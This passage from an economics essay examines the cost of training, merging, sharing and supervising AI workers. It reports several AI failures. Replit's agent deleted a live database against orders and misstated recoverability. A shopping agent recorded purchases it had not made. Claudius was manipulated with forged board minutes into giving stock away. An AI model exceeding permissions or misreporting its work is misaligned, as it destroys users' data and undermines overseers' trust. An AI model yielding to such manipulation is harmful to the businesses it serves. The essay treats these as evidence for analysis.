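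Keeping the weights fixed prevents catastrophic forgetting, but a rule in the agent's notes that helps with one kind of task may still mislead it on another. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) therefore has the agent decide which tasks should use each skill it saves, and checks whether learning one kind of task changes the agent's results on the others.

### What deployed models can learn on the job in 2026

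In August 2025, Amodei said there was some evidence that continual learning was less difficult than it seemed. According to Transformer, his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that somebody would solve it "in a satisfying way" in 2026. In March 2026, Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik still thought that AI systems stop learning once they are in use. According to the Indian Express' *Why AI systems don't learn on their own*, their paper describes experts collecting new data and rebuilding models by hand whenever conditions change.

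Firms still rarely update a working agent's weights because, according to Tablan and colleagues, doing so takes training equipment, risks forgetting, and requires another round of quality and safety tests for every new version. But the system as a whole can now learn without changing its weights. *Continual Learning Exam* counts changes to saved notes and skills as learning, as well as changes to weights, and current products such as Codex and Claude Cowork can update their notes and skills. They mostly follow fixed rules about what to save, with some choice left to the agent.

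The exam, published in October 2026, tests how well this works. It has 120 series of five assignments, covering 89 professional roles. In one series, a chip designer has to list the bug fixes a chip needs, use the list to diagnose a fault, adapt the fixes, check them for security, and write a notice for customers. Agents can save notes throughout, but their weights don't change. The best of 17 systems, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the assignments and finished 23.3% of the series, even with feedback and a second try after each failure.

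These scores understate how often agents pass the assignments they reach, because an agent that fails one assignment automatically fails the rest of the series. An agent with a constant 76% chance of passing each assignment it reached would pass 47% of all assignments and complete 25% of the series in full, which almost exactly matches the best system's results. The scores also don't show how much the agent learned, because it can fail through lack of ability as well as lack of memory. Only a comparison with the same agent starting each assignment without its notes would distinguish these causes.

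Some researchers update a model's weights while it works. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that retrains an agent on the job and replays earlier experience during training. On the one task tested, this led to less forgetting and better results on later scenarios than keeping the experience in context. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) studied models that predict maintenance needs at the engineering company Bosch as 25 product configurations entered production over five years. Continual learning reduced cost-related measures by more than 40% compared with other methods. Those models do one narrow job, so the result is weak evidence about office roles.

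A copy may also be able to learn a role without new weights. Dwarkesh Podcast describes the hope that a model could keep its whole first six months at a firm in context, roughly the time some employers say a new hire needs to become worth having. Suppose those months produce five million tokens. At $5 per million, processing them costs $25. Doing this for each of 40 tasks a day costs $1,000 a day, and even a 90% discount for text already processed leaves $100. Over 250 working days, that comes to $25,000, more than the $15,000 Erdil and Besiroglu estimated for a whole AI worker. Looking up a few relevant notes costs less than a cent, but the agent has to identify which ones it needs.

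Saved notes change the formula for the cost of a filled position because they can lengthen L for what an agent learns about its position. L was one session for GPT-5, but with notes it can extend for as long as the information stays true, provided the agent finds the right note and follows it.

### The hours people put in

In most of these examples, the computing would cost a few hundred dollars or less. The human work is harder to price because the researchers seldom report how long it took. More than 50 professionals wrote the assignments for *Continual Learning Exam* and 16,125 criteria for marking them, about 27 per assignment. Two other people reviewed each assignment. For *SkillsBench*, 142 contributors submitted 400 tasks, of which 87 made it into the final set.

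Yoon and colleagues avoided most of this work by having GPT-5.4 write and grade the tasks. At $60 an hour, an expert spending just one hour on each of the 142 tasks for one program would have cost about $8,500, roughly 18 times as much as all of MAGE's computing. Yoon and colleagues mention an earlier project that employed 634 annotators over six months to collect about 22,000 tasks. Another project produced 10,400 examples automatically for $5,727 in fees, or 55 cents each.

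Cheap training tasks and grading contain more mistakes. People checked 150 of MAGE's generated tasks and found that 16% were unclear or impossible, for instance because a file was missing. GPT-5.4's grades agreed with the official test program only 80% of the time. The agent still improved, so the training doesn't have to be perfect, but a payroll department might want more accurate tasks and grading.

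At $8,500 per program, training for a dozen programs costs about $100,000, or about $10 per copy if 10,000 copies fill the same role. Position training is different because there may be no manual to start from, as is presumably the case at most bakeries. When Yoon and colleagues randomly removed three-quarters of the LibreOffice spreadsheet manual, the trained agent's success rate fell from 34.0% to 17.0%, close to the 14.9% it achieved without any plan.

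## Whether what one copy learns can be given to the others

The formula for the cost of a filled position divides T by n and F by m, so it assumes that what one copy learns can be passed to every copy that needs it. A firm might try to do this by duplicating a copy that has already learned a role, combining what several copies learned while working separately, or using in one organisation what a copy learned in another.

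### Why duplication isn't enough

Duplication is an easy way to add a worker, but it doesn't add knowledge to a worker that already has some of its own. Suppose fifty identical copies start in fifty different accounting jobs and work for a year. The firm can then replace them all with duplicates of the best one, but it keeps only that copy's year of experience and loses what the other forty-nine learned.

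Writers on an online forum have argued about whether AI workers could do better than this. One expected AI minds to split and merge freely. Once one mind had mastered contract law, it would pass the relevant weights to the others, giving them years of experience in milliseconds. On this view, people need markets and contracts because they can't merge their minds, and an AGI would have little use for either.

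A critic doubted that copies of an AI share knowledge more easily than people do. You can paste one copy's context into another's, but the second copy's context eventually fills up. You could train the lessons into the weights instead, but a model that absorbed lessons from all over the world might forget earlier ones. The first writer replied that a summary would usually be enough. People become competent at most jobs within six months to three years, and much of what they learn in that time is general knowledge of the profession, which an AI would already have. The rest is mostly about who the clients and colleagues are and what they want. Another commenter compared sharing weights to reusing software. Anyone can copy code from another program, but adapting it is expensive and it may introduce security problems.

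The first writer is right that one model can have many skills, since the leading models are good at nearly everything from law to programming. For a long time, though, developers did this by training one model on all those subjects together. Combining separately trained models is a different problem, and researchers have tested several ways to do it.

### Averaging the changes

The simplest way is to average the weights. Let θ₀ be the weights of the original model, and let θ₁ and θ₂ be the weights of two copies after separate training. The differences τ₁ = θ₁ − θ₀ and τ₂ = θ₂ − θ₀, called task vectors, contain everything the training changed. The merged model is

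**θ₀ + (τ₁ + τ₂)/2**

Averaging the copies' weights requires no further training, but if a payroll copy has raised one weight by 0.4 and a purchasing copy has left it alone, the merged model gets only half the change. If the purchasing copy has lowered it by 0.4, the two changes cancel. Adding the changes instead of averaging them keeps each at full strength, including those that interfere with what the other copy learned.

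*Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models* (Lee, Eo and colleagues, 2026) measures this disagreement as the variance of the changes, which is the average of their squares minus the square of their average. The variance is 0.16 − 0 = 0.16 for changes of +0.4 and −0.4, and 0.16 − 0.16 = 0 for two changes of +0.4.

Of the 22 merges they examined, 15 were harmless, meaning only that the merged model did about as well as the original model or better. The other seven did serious damage. In one, a maths specialist and a programming specialist each solved more than 82% of a set of school maths problems, but the model made by averaging them solved 23%. On a programming test, the specialists scored 34.1% and 59.8%, and the merged model scored 13.4%. A warning score based on the variance flagged five of the seven damaging merges and none of the harmless ones.

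Lee and colleagues also offer a repair, which removes the parts of the averaged change that are small compared with the disagreement. For the maths and programming pair, this brought the score on the school problems back up to 82.4%. But on harder maths problems, the repaired model scored 30.2%, far below the maths specialist's 53.6%. Its average over six general tests was 67.8%, almost the same as the original model's 68.0%, so the firm mostly ends up with the model it had before training.

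Copies also get harder to merge the longer they train apart. Lee and colleagues trained one copy of a small model on Japanese web pages and another on biomedical abstracts. At a fixed learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights), the warning score grew roughly with the square root of the amount of text, so four times as much text roughly doubled it. After a billion tokens each, the copies could still be merged without harm. After up to another billion tokens at five times the learning rate, both had improved in their own fields, but averaging them produced a model that scored 20.3 points below the original.

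The results are worse with eight copies. In *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026) merged 25 random groups of eight models, each fine-tuned for a different task with small add-on weights. In two-thirds of the groups, at least one task lost more than 30% of its score. Only one group kept every task's loss within 10%. The damage depended much more on the choice of tasks than on the merging method. In another set of merges, an averaged model could tell positive film reviews from negative ones almost as well as the specialist (94.5% against 96.0%), but its score on working out what a pronoun refers to fell from 78.9% to 19.7%.

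Cao and colleagues explain this by how the copies represent the same input internally. If the representations have d dimensions and the two most different ones are a distance Δ apart, they put the smallest squared error that any averaging method can achieve at

**Δ² · d/(2(d + 1))**

No way of averaging can get below this limit. In one dimension, the limit is Δ²/4, because the best compromise between two points is the midpoint, which is Δ/2 from each. As the number of dimensions grows, the limit approaches Δ²/2.

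Cao and colleagues also found that conflicts between the weight changes themselves hardly predicted which merges would fail, which seems to contradict Lee and colleagues. The two results may be compatible, because Cao's measures are ratios and angles, which are the same for a small disagreement as for a large one with the same proportions, while Lee's score depends on the size of the disagreement. Both groups found that counting how often changes have opposite signs is a poor guide to whether a merge will fail.

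Companies often have many fine-tuned versions of one model left over from different projects. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (Hitit, Girrbach and Akata, 2025) tested whether merging such a collection produces a better general model, using twelve public versions of each of four models. Only the oldest and simplest method, adding up the task vectors, reliably helped, and the gain was generally less than 1%. Tests also usually check one skill at a time, which can miss interference between skills, according to the survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026). A merged accountant might pass separate tests on payroll and on tax and still do badly when a payslip requires both.

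### Letting specialists correct one student

A more successful method uses the specialists as teachers for a single model, the student. The student attempts a task in one specialist's field. At each word of the student's answer, the computer compares the probabilities that the student and the specialist give to every possible next word. If p is the student's probability for a word and q is the specialist's, the training reduces the sum of

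**p · log(p/q)**

over all the words. The sum is zero when the two agree completely. Because the student writes the answer itself, it gets corrections at the points where it goes wrong. It wouldn't get these from studying the specialist's finished answers, which seldom contain the student's mistakes.

Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Consolidate*, tested this on six specialists that had all started from one model and then moved far from it through long separate training. Two of them specialised in reasoning and two in business tasks. The researchers measured how much of the specialists' average improvement the combined model kept:

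| How they combined the six specialists | Share of the improvement kept |
|---|---|
| Retraining on the specialists' correct answers | 10.7% |
| Averaging all the weights | 24.1% |
| Best of three ways of merging weights | 42.3% |
| Best earlier method using specialists as teachers | 79.8% |
| The new recipe | 97.0% |

The new recipe starts from the average of all the weights. The averaged model is poor as a final result, but starting from it brings the student's choice of words closer to the specialists', which makes their corrections easier to use. The student then practises mainly on tasks that a specialist can do and the original model couldn't. A frozen copy of the averaged model serves as an extra teacher to protect existing skills. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) describes a similar approach that merges five specialists' weights and then uses the specialists as teachers.

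The 97% figure is an average, and some lessons transferred less well. The combined model kept about 85% of the domain reasoning specialist's gain, but it outperformed the perception specialist, which raised the average. The specialists' own improvement was also small, from an average score of 70.1 for the original model to 73.7.

Developers now build large models this way. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Korean model with 250 billion weights that combines twelve specialists in fields such as maths, programming, search and safety. Twelve models of that size don't fit on the chips together, so the developers keep the specialists in ordinary memory and load each one when a task needs it. Only one specialist corrects the combined model on each task, so the computing for corrections doesn't grow with the number of specialists. The developers wanted the combined model to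 match all twelve specialists, so they chose not to reward it for beating them.

That is encouraging for role training, because a developer could train copies in different roles at the same time and then combine them. It is less clearly useful to the furniture maker. Liang and colleagues' main training run used about 42,000 new tasks (164 batches of 256), and each specialist had to be better than the original model at a large set of them. An accountant who has spent a year learning about forty customers may not have 40,000 tasks on which that knowledge helps.

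### Pooling records and notes

A firm could instead record what every copy does and use the records to train one model for all of them. Liang and colleagues' 10.7% result is a reason for caution, because retraining on correct answers is a version of this method. But they note that earlier studies got most of the improvement this way when the specialists had stayed close to the original model. If a firm updated its shared model every week, its copies would have little time to drift.

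Written notes are easier still to combine, since the copies can all save them in one place. Notes also make it easier to keep lessons that seem to conflict. Suppose there are two clients named Miller, and one copy learns that Miller's invoices are due in sixty days while another learns that they are due in thirty. A note can record which Miller each lesson applies to. If the copies stored the lessons in their weights instead, averaging the weights might cancel the lessons out or leave a model that is unreliable on both.

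The disadvantage of notes is that they accumulate quickly. If fifty copies each save five notes a day, they have 62,500 after 250 working days. At 100 tokens per note, that is over six million tokens, so each copy has to search for the few it needs, and agents do worse when the collection is large. Somebody also has to remove notes that are wrong or out of date so that one copy's mistake doesn't spread to the others.

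### When the workplace holds the lesson

What one group of workers learns can reach the next, even though people can't merge their minds. Levitt, List and Syverson (2013), in *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing*, used detailed records from a large car maker's assembly plant. Quality improved as the first shift gained experience, and when a second shift began work, it started near the quality the first had reached. If the improvement had depended mainly on the first workers' own skills and knowledge, the second shift would have had to repeat much of their learning.

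Levitt and colleagues conclude that the workers were important in discovering things but did not retain most of the knowledge themselves. This fits the plant's systems for measuring and improving productivity. For example, if a worker notices that a door seal keeps catching and an engineer changes the tool to prevent this, the next person on that part of the line doesn't need to learn about the problem.

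Another copy of an AI worker at the same plant may need little training, even if it can't receive anything from the first copy's weights, because the plant has already incurred F and the new copy benefits from it. But a perfect duplicate of an experienced AI worker, sent to another company's plant, would leave most of the knowledge behind, so the car maker would do better to send the tool.

A car plant is a favourable place for sharing what workers learn, because it makes the same product all day and can count the defects. An accounts office with one employee has no engineer to turn each discovery into a better tool. If its accountant learns to watch for a certain supplier's mistakes, probably nobody else will learn to do so unless someone asks the accountant to write it down.

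### What the best agents do differently

Software can pass on some of what the best workers do, even when they can't explain it themselves. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 customer-service agents, mostly in the Philippines, who answered questions from small American businesses about a company's software. The company introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies during each chat. Its developers had trained it on past conversations, labelled with their outcomes and whether the agent was a top performer.

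The company gave different agents access at different times, so the researchers could compare how agents' work changed after they got the assistant with the work of colleagues who didn't have it yet. On average, agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour. The least skilled fifth resolved 36% more, while the most skilled fifth resolved no more per hour and had slightly worse resolution rates and customer satisfaction. New agents with the assistant reached about 2.5 problems an hour after two months, while agents without it took eight to ten months.

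The assistant probably helped by spreading the best agents' methods to the others. After it was introduced, weaker agents' messages became more like those of stronger agents. Agents also kept some of the improvement during outages, when the assistant made no suggestions, so they had apparently learned from it. But the assistant also linked to technical documents and helped agents write better English, so some of the gain may not have come from the top performers.

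This is the best evidence here that unspoken knowledge can spread from one worker to thousands. The company had records of good agents calming angry customers and a way to tell which conversations had gone well, so nobody had to write down how to do it. An AI worker's employer could record everything it does, so this approach should be easier to apply to copies. The employer would still need to know which work was good, which is easier to judge at a help desk than in town planning, where a block of flats can take six years to build.

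Training also needs enough examples. In the journal version, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) report that the assistant helped most with problems that were moderately rare for human agents but for which it still had adequate training data. If one copy has met a problem only once, a note is a better way to share what it learned than training.

### The value of copies that differ

The top agents increasingly followed the assistant's suggestions, even though this made their conversations slightly worse. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that those conversations are also used to train later versions of the assistant. If the best agents stop thinking of their own answers, those versions may be worse at handling new problems.

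Copies of an AI could run into this problem sooner than human agents, who differ whether or not their employer wants them to. The copies start out identical, so they differ only because of what has happened to them since they started work. A firm that merges its copies every night keeps them from drifting so far apart that merging fails, but it gives each copy only a day to discover something the others don't know. If the firm waits a year, the copies may have more to teach one another but be much harder to combine. The firm could keep a few copies out of the merge to try other methods, but those copies would miss what the others learn.

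### Lessons that one firm won't give another

Lessons often don't pass between organisations because their owner doesn't want to share them. The makers of the customer-service assistant trained it on their client's conversations. A rival software company would have liked the same lessons, but the client had good reason to refuse. Such conversations also contain information about the client's customers, which the client may have promised to keep private. A firm that hires AI workers can use the contract to bar the supplier from training on anything the workers see.

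A term like that keeps a lesson inside the firm even if it would be useful everywhere, so a lesson that belongs in T ends up in F. Suppose it costs $10,000 to learn a better way of getting customers to pay late invoices, and 10,000 AI accountants at 1,000 firms could use it. The lesson costs $1 per accountant if they all share it, but $1,000 per accountant if every firm has ten accountants and has to learn it separately.

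Human accountants who change jobs take what they have learned about late invoices with them, and honest ones keep their old employer's customer information confidential. An AI worker could similarly write up its method without the customers' names, but the firm would have to trust it to leave out the confidential details or pay somebody to check.

*FlexOlmo* (2025) describes a way to share what a model learned from private data without sharing the data. Each data owner trains its own module alongside a frozen public model, which keeps the modules compatible. The developer then joins them into one model that sends each piece of text to the modules best suited to it. Owners can later have their modules removed. In tests on datasets that stood in for private ones, a model combining several modules performed significantly better than the public model.

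This protects the documents, though a module might still reveal some of what was in them. It doesn't protect the advantage the firm got from its documents, since anybody using the combined model gets the skill. Bakeries in different towns might agree to that, but two hedge funds probably wouldn't.

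## What beginners' mistakes and supervision cost

If a copy can't get a lesson from another copy, its employer has to pay for it to learn that lesson itself. Economists know roughly what this costs for human workers, and classes are a small part of the total.

### New hires and new doctors

John Barron, Mark Berger and Dan Black studied surveys in which American employers estimated the time spent training their latest recruit. It came to roughly 150 hours in the first three months. Few of those hours were in formal courses. For the rest, managers and co-workers explained things or the recruit watched other people work. Watching takes little of anyone else's time, so the 100 hours of colleagues' time assumed earlier is probably a bit high for an average American job.

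Blatter, Muehlemann and Schenker estimated in 2012 that hiring a skilled worker in Switzerland costs between 10 and 17 weeks' wages. Their estimate includes advertising, interviews, the newcomer's initial low output and the working time that colleagues lose. A firm that copies its workers needs no interviews, but it avoids the low output and lost time only if the copy arrives knowing the job or can learn it without help.

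These surveys count hours and mostly miss the harm that beginners do. Researchers can look for that harm in hospitals, because in many countries a new class of doctors starts work on the same date every year. A 2011 review of 39 studies, led by John Young, concluded that deaths rise and efficiency falls around the changeover, most clearly in the larger and better studies, but the results varied too widely to estimate the size of either effect. A later review of 113 studies, by Cheryl Zogg and colleagues, found no difference in deaths or serious complications.

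Even if the later review is right, supervising new doctors costs money. A hospital where a senior doctor checks every prescription in July may have no extra deaths, but it still pays for the senior doctor's time. Employers of AI workers have the same choice between paying for mistakes and paying somebody to catch them.

### A beginner in charge of a shop

One of the best-documented AI beginners in a real job is Claudius, a copy of Claude Sonnet 3.7 that ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in early 2025. Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI systems, gave it a small fridge and some baskets to sell from. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers through Slack, while people from Andon Labs filled the shelves.

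When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. For a time it told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. The shop's worst loss came from a batch of metal cubes that Claudius sold for less than it had paid. It also offered Anthropic's staff a 25% discount, although they were nearly all of its customers. When one of them pointed this out, Claudius announced a plan to drop discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

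The discounts matter most for the cost of training. A human shopkeeper would probably make that mistake only once. Claudius's employer paid for the mistake and for somebody's time to explain it, but Claudius still didn't learn to avoid it.

Anthropic thought that better tools and instructions would prevent many of the errors, and its second report, *Project Vend* (2025), describes the results of supplying them. The developers switched to newer models but didn't train them to run a shop. They gave Claudius software for tracking customers, a stock list that always showed what it had paid for each item, and a way to collect money before placing an order. One of the most effective changes was requiring Claudius to research prices and delivery dates before quoting them. Prices went up and waits got longer, but both became realistic. Weeks with a loss mostly disappeared, and the business expanded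 to New York and London.

That is good evidence for cheap copies, since a checklist written in San Francisco costs nothing to reuse in London. But Anthropic also attributes the improvement partly to its staff getting tired of pestering Claudius for discounts, and customers at a new workplace wouldn't be tired of that yet.

In November 2025, nearly 70 journalists at *The Wall Street Journal* could message the machine, according to the newspaper's account, carried by To Vima. They talked the older version into setting every price to zero and giving away a PlayStation 5, which left it more than $1,000 in the red. The improved version, supervised by a second agent, held out until a reporter produced forged minutes of a board meeting that suspended all profit-making, and then everything was free again. Few shops have customers who try this hard to make them lose money, so the losses are better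 evidence of how easily the agent could be fooled than of what an ordinary employer would have to pay.

Developers could let agents make their first mistakes in a simulated shop, where selling a tungsten cube too cheaply loses no real money. Andon Labs built one, Vending-Bench, before the real shop opened, but as a test rather than for training. Anthropic thinks simulations are limited because real customers do things the designers didn't think of. For example, a simulation can't include forged board minutes until someone thinks of them. A journalist has now done so, and every future copy can practise against them.

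### A harder job

By June 2026, Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson was saying of the vending business, "I don't actually think humans can do much better" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*). The same article reports that when about 25 journalists at *Fortune* gave their shopping lists to another of the company's agents, the agent lost track of several orders, recorded purchases it hadn't made, and bought everything in a rush the night before the deadline. Petersson has an interest in promoting the vending business but not in publicizing the shopping failures, and he admitted that the shopping agent did well with one task and badly with a hundred at once.

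Andon Labs had meanwhile rented a shop in San Francisco. It opened the shop in April 2026 and gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a credit card to run it. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) gives Luna's own estimate of about $14,300 in monthly costs and $6,000 to $8,000 in revenue, a loss of at least $6,300 a month. Reports of the total loss conflict. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* has the shop down $62,000 after four months, while a reporter quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) found about $60,000 still in the account a month later, which would imply a loss of about $40,000. One of the two figures may come from confusing the money lost with the money left.

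Luna's inexperience doesn't account for all of this loss. The rent alone is $7,500 a month, and a person selling candles, paperbacks and board games at that address might have lost money too. Nobody ran a second shop with a human beginner in charge, so there is nothing to compare Luna's results with.

The shop's accounts also leave out the time people spend correcting Luna. According to Entrepreneur, one employee complained of having to "boss the boss" because Luna forgets things. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that in August Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but that it had forgotten the policy it wrote and somebody had to remind it. In photographs of the shop floor, Luna keeps mistaking a built-in electrical cover for a loose coaster and asking a clerk to pick it up. Each of these interruptions takes a minute or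 two. A human manager would also cause them in the first week, but then they would stop.

### When supervision never ends

A supervisor's hours are a training cost only if the worker eventually no longer needs supervision. If somebody has to check a copy's output for as long as the copy is in use, those hours belong in r, the running cost.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that this will be normal. In their model, every task has a cost to automate and a cost to verify. The cost to automate falls as computing gets cheaper and data accumulate. The cost to verify depends on human time, the checker's experience, and how long it takes before anyone can tell whether the work was good. AI caught on first in chat, pictures and short pieces of code, where a person can judge the result in seconds. As agents take on longer jobs, the work keeps getting cheaper to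 do but not to check.

Checking an AI's work can cost much more than producing it. Suppose an AI analyst uses $1 of computing to write a report, and a person paid $60 an hour spends an hour making sure it is right. The checked report costs $61. If the price of computing falls by 90%, the report still costs $60.10, a saving of about 1.5%.

Catalini and colleagues expect many firms to skip the hour of checking, because the firm keeps the whole saving while other people bear part of the damage. They also expect a shortage of people who can check. Senior accountants can recognise a wrong ledger because they spent years as juniors filling in ledgers, and if AI does the juniors' work, nobody gains that experience. The proposed remedy is for people to practise in simulations as well. MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow’s AI economy, what’s the role of humans?* (2026), a summary of the paper, says this could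 compress years of experience into months.

The weak point is the assumption that checking must stay expensive. People rarely verify work by looking at all of it. An auditor samples the invoices, and a programmer writes a test once and runs it many times. Whether the cost of checking falls along with the cost of doing the work is an empirical question, and most of the evidence so far comes from software.

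### What a company did when its output doubled

In June 2025, the technology chief of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to double their output within a year by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers for 28 months. It counted pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before they are added. By April 2026, the average active developer was producing 44 a month, up from 21.

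The company as a whole was then producing 3.1 times as many changes as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them. Here is what happened to the reviews:

| Share of changes that got | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A review with a written comment by a person | about 39% | about 21% |
| A review by AI | about 19% | about 84% |

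Because the number of changes tripled, people were still reviewing about 2.4 times as many as before. Most of the increase was in approvals without a comment. Reviews with a comment rose by a factor of about 1.7, which is hardly more per reviewer than at the start. So each person did barely more careful checking than before, as Catalini and colleagues would predict, and the company handled the extra changes by letting more code through without careful checking.

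Surprisingly, the share of changes that the company later had to undo stayed flat or fell slightly. Perhaps much of the old reviewing was unnecessary, in which case checking was never as scarce as it looked. Or the defects may take years to show, such as code that works but that nobody understands well enough to change. He and colleagues rule out only a sudden drop in quality.

Other companies are under the same pressure. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reports a survey of about 200 developers in which 69% agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep pace with agents, and 51% found it hard to spot problems in plausible-looking code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of ordinary changes, but the share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for changes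 with traces of AI. That gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, so it may reflect who uses AI more than how reviewers treat AI-assisted changes.

Each review is expensive. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) cites a figure from Google that engineers spend about an hour getting an average code change of their own through review. At $60 an hour, that is $60 per change, not counting the reviewer's time. The paper recommends matching the checks to the risk, so that a change to a payment system gets several and a corrected typo gets almost none. A firm could treat its AI accountant the same way and have a person approve only the large payments.

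### Copies that supervise copies

Supervision would get cheaper if copies could do it themselves. In an early attempt, Claudius was given an AI boss called Seymour Cash, which had to approve financial decisions and set weekly targets. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Seymour also tripled the number of refunds, and it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic suspects that the shop made money in spite of Seymour. Seymour and Claudius ran on the same model, so they had many of the same blind spots.

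Newer models are better supervisors than older ones, but they still accept many wrong changes. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, gave three Claude 5.5 models 90 code changes to review. All the changes had passed the usual tests, but 55 were wrong by a stricter standard. Opus, the largest model, accepted 67% of the wrong changes at its low-effort setting and 45% at its high-effort setting. No model did better at any setting. The models rejected correct changes in only 27 of 315 reviews.

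These figures may be too harsh, because for 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the task description may not have required what the stricter test checks. But Shen's organisation makes a tool that relies on AI reviewers, so it had no obvious reason to make them look bad.

Opus's reviews cost less than nine cents each on average. Five minutes of a person's time costs $5 at $60 an hour, so a firm could buy more than fifty AI reviews for the same money. If reviewers made their mistakes independently and each missed 45% of bad changes, two together would miss 0.45 × 0.45, or about 20%, and five would miss under 2%. But copies of one model don't make independent mistakes, and if they all misread a task in the same way, extra reviews won't catch the resulting errors. Catalini and colleagues say that, for this reason, using AI to check AI creates false confidence. A firm can get some independence by using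 models from different developers, or by having the reviewer run the code instead of just reading it.

*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues the opposite, that agents can already do everything human reviewers do at lower cost. It also argues that people reviewing agents' work approve it because it looks right and the tests pass, so their review provides no real assurance. The silent approvals at He's company make the second claim believable. Shen's results count against the first, unless human reviewers would have missed as many of those changes, which Shen and colleagues didn't test.

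### The months before it pays

A firm's existing staff also have to learn how to work with AI, and output can fall while they do. In a trial by METR, 16 experienced programmers working on mature projects were 19% slower with the AI tools of early 2025, although they had expected to be 24% faster. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (Farrag, 2026) discusses this trial alongside records from more than 10,000 developers, in which 98% more completed changes accompanied 91% more review time, while the organisations delivered software no faster. Kristina McElheran and colleagues found in 2025 that adopting AI lowered productivity at first among American manufacturers, especially in older firms, and that gains came later. Their data mostly predate AI agents.

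He and colleagues found no dip. Developers produced about 12% more as soon as they adopted AI, and about twice as much after nine months of use. The company was an unusually favourable place to adopt AI, with no limits on what developers could spend on the tools. Even there, the gain was 44% in code repositories created since 2022 but only 12% in older ones, which was indistinguishable from chance. The gain may be smaller in older code because working on it takes more of the unwritten local knowledge that newcomers lack, but its older technology could also be a reason.

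So a dip is common but not inevitable. It is also a different kind of cost from s. Once a firm's staff have learned to work with one AI accountant, they will find the second much easier to work with, and if the dip comes from reorganising the office, it happens only once, however many copies arrive.

Figures for this period are easier to find for spending on computing than for spending on people. The company in He's study spent $42 per developer on Claude Code in July 2025 and $856 in April 2026, a monthly rate that comes to over $10,000 a year. Output per developer rose about 1.7 times over those months, so spending on the tool per change went up about twelvefold. These figures exclude the engineers' time. The Information reported in 2025 that OpenAI was charging at least $10 million for projects in which its own engineers adapted a model to one customer. In the formula this is F, which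 a firm's copies share. With ten copies, each one's share is at least $1 million, which a bakery could not afford. Such customers presumably want much more than a trained accountant, and the price includes OpenAI's profit.

### One mistake, ten thousand copies

Human beginners repeat each other's mistakes at their employers' expense, but a developer can correct a mistake once for all copies of an AI. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software founders, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had told the agent to change nothing without permission, but it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. It then wrongly told him that the data couldn't be recovered. Replit responded by automatically separating the databases its agents use for development from the ones customers depend on, so other customers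 were protected without first losing a database.

The trouble is that until somebody makes the correction, every copy can make the same mistake. Suppose the mistake costs e dollars each time, a copy has occasion to make it q times a week, and t weeks go by before somebody notices and fixes it for all n copies, at a cost of K. The average cost per copy is

**qte + K/n**

A human beginner who makes the mistake once and then learns from it costs e. When n is large, K/n is negligible, so copies are cheaper than human beginners if qt is less than 1, which means somebody has to fix the mistake before the average copy has made it once.

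Suppose 10,000 copies of an AI accountant each make a $50 mistake once a week, and a single $5,000 repair fixes them all. If somebody makes the repair after one working day, the copies will have made the mistake about 2,000 times, at a cost of $10.50 per copy including the repair. With human accountants who each made it once, the mistake would cost $50 per person. If the repair takes four weeks, the copies will have made the mistake 40,000 times, at $200.50 per copy. If nobody notices it until the annual audit, the cost is about $2,600 per copy, or $26 million in all.

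Mistakes are easier to notice when there are many copies. If each of 10,000 copies makes a certain mistake once every four years, it happens about fifty times a week, and the developer may hear of it within days. A single employer might take it for bad luck. This only helps with mistakes that somebody sees, like a missing database, and not with a plausible entry in the wrong column. Mistakes made by many copies at once can also do more harm than the same number spread over years. One accountant who misses a tax deadline pays a fine, but if every accountant in a city misses it, the tax office has a crisis. Anthropic raises the same worry about shops, since agents built on similar models may go wrong for similar reasons.

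Developers can limit the damage by releasing changes gradually. If they try a new version in 100 positions for a week before giving it to the other 9,900, the weekly mistake costs $5,000 instead of $500,000, provided somebody checks those 100 closely. The number of supervisors needed depends on the size of the trial, not on how many copies eventually use the new version.

None of this helps with a mistake that can happen in only one place. If the furniture maker's AI accountant pays the wrong Miller, somebody there has to notice the payment and get the money back.

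## Whether training or computing takes the larger share of the cost

Which part of c = r + T/(nL) + s/L is largest depends on the numbers. Suppose a copy costs $10,000 a year to run, training for its role costs $2 million, settling each copy into its position costs $5,000, and everything it learns goes out of date after a year. If there is only one copy, it costs

$10,000 + $2,000,000 + $5,000 = $2,015,000,

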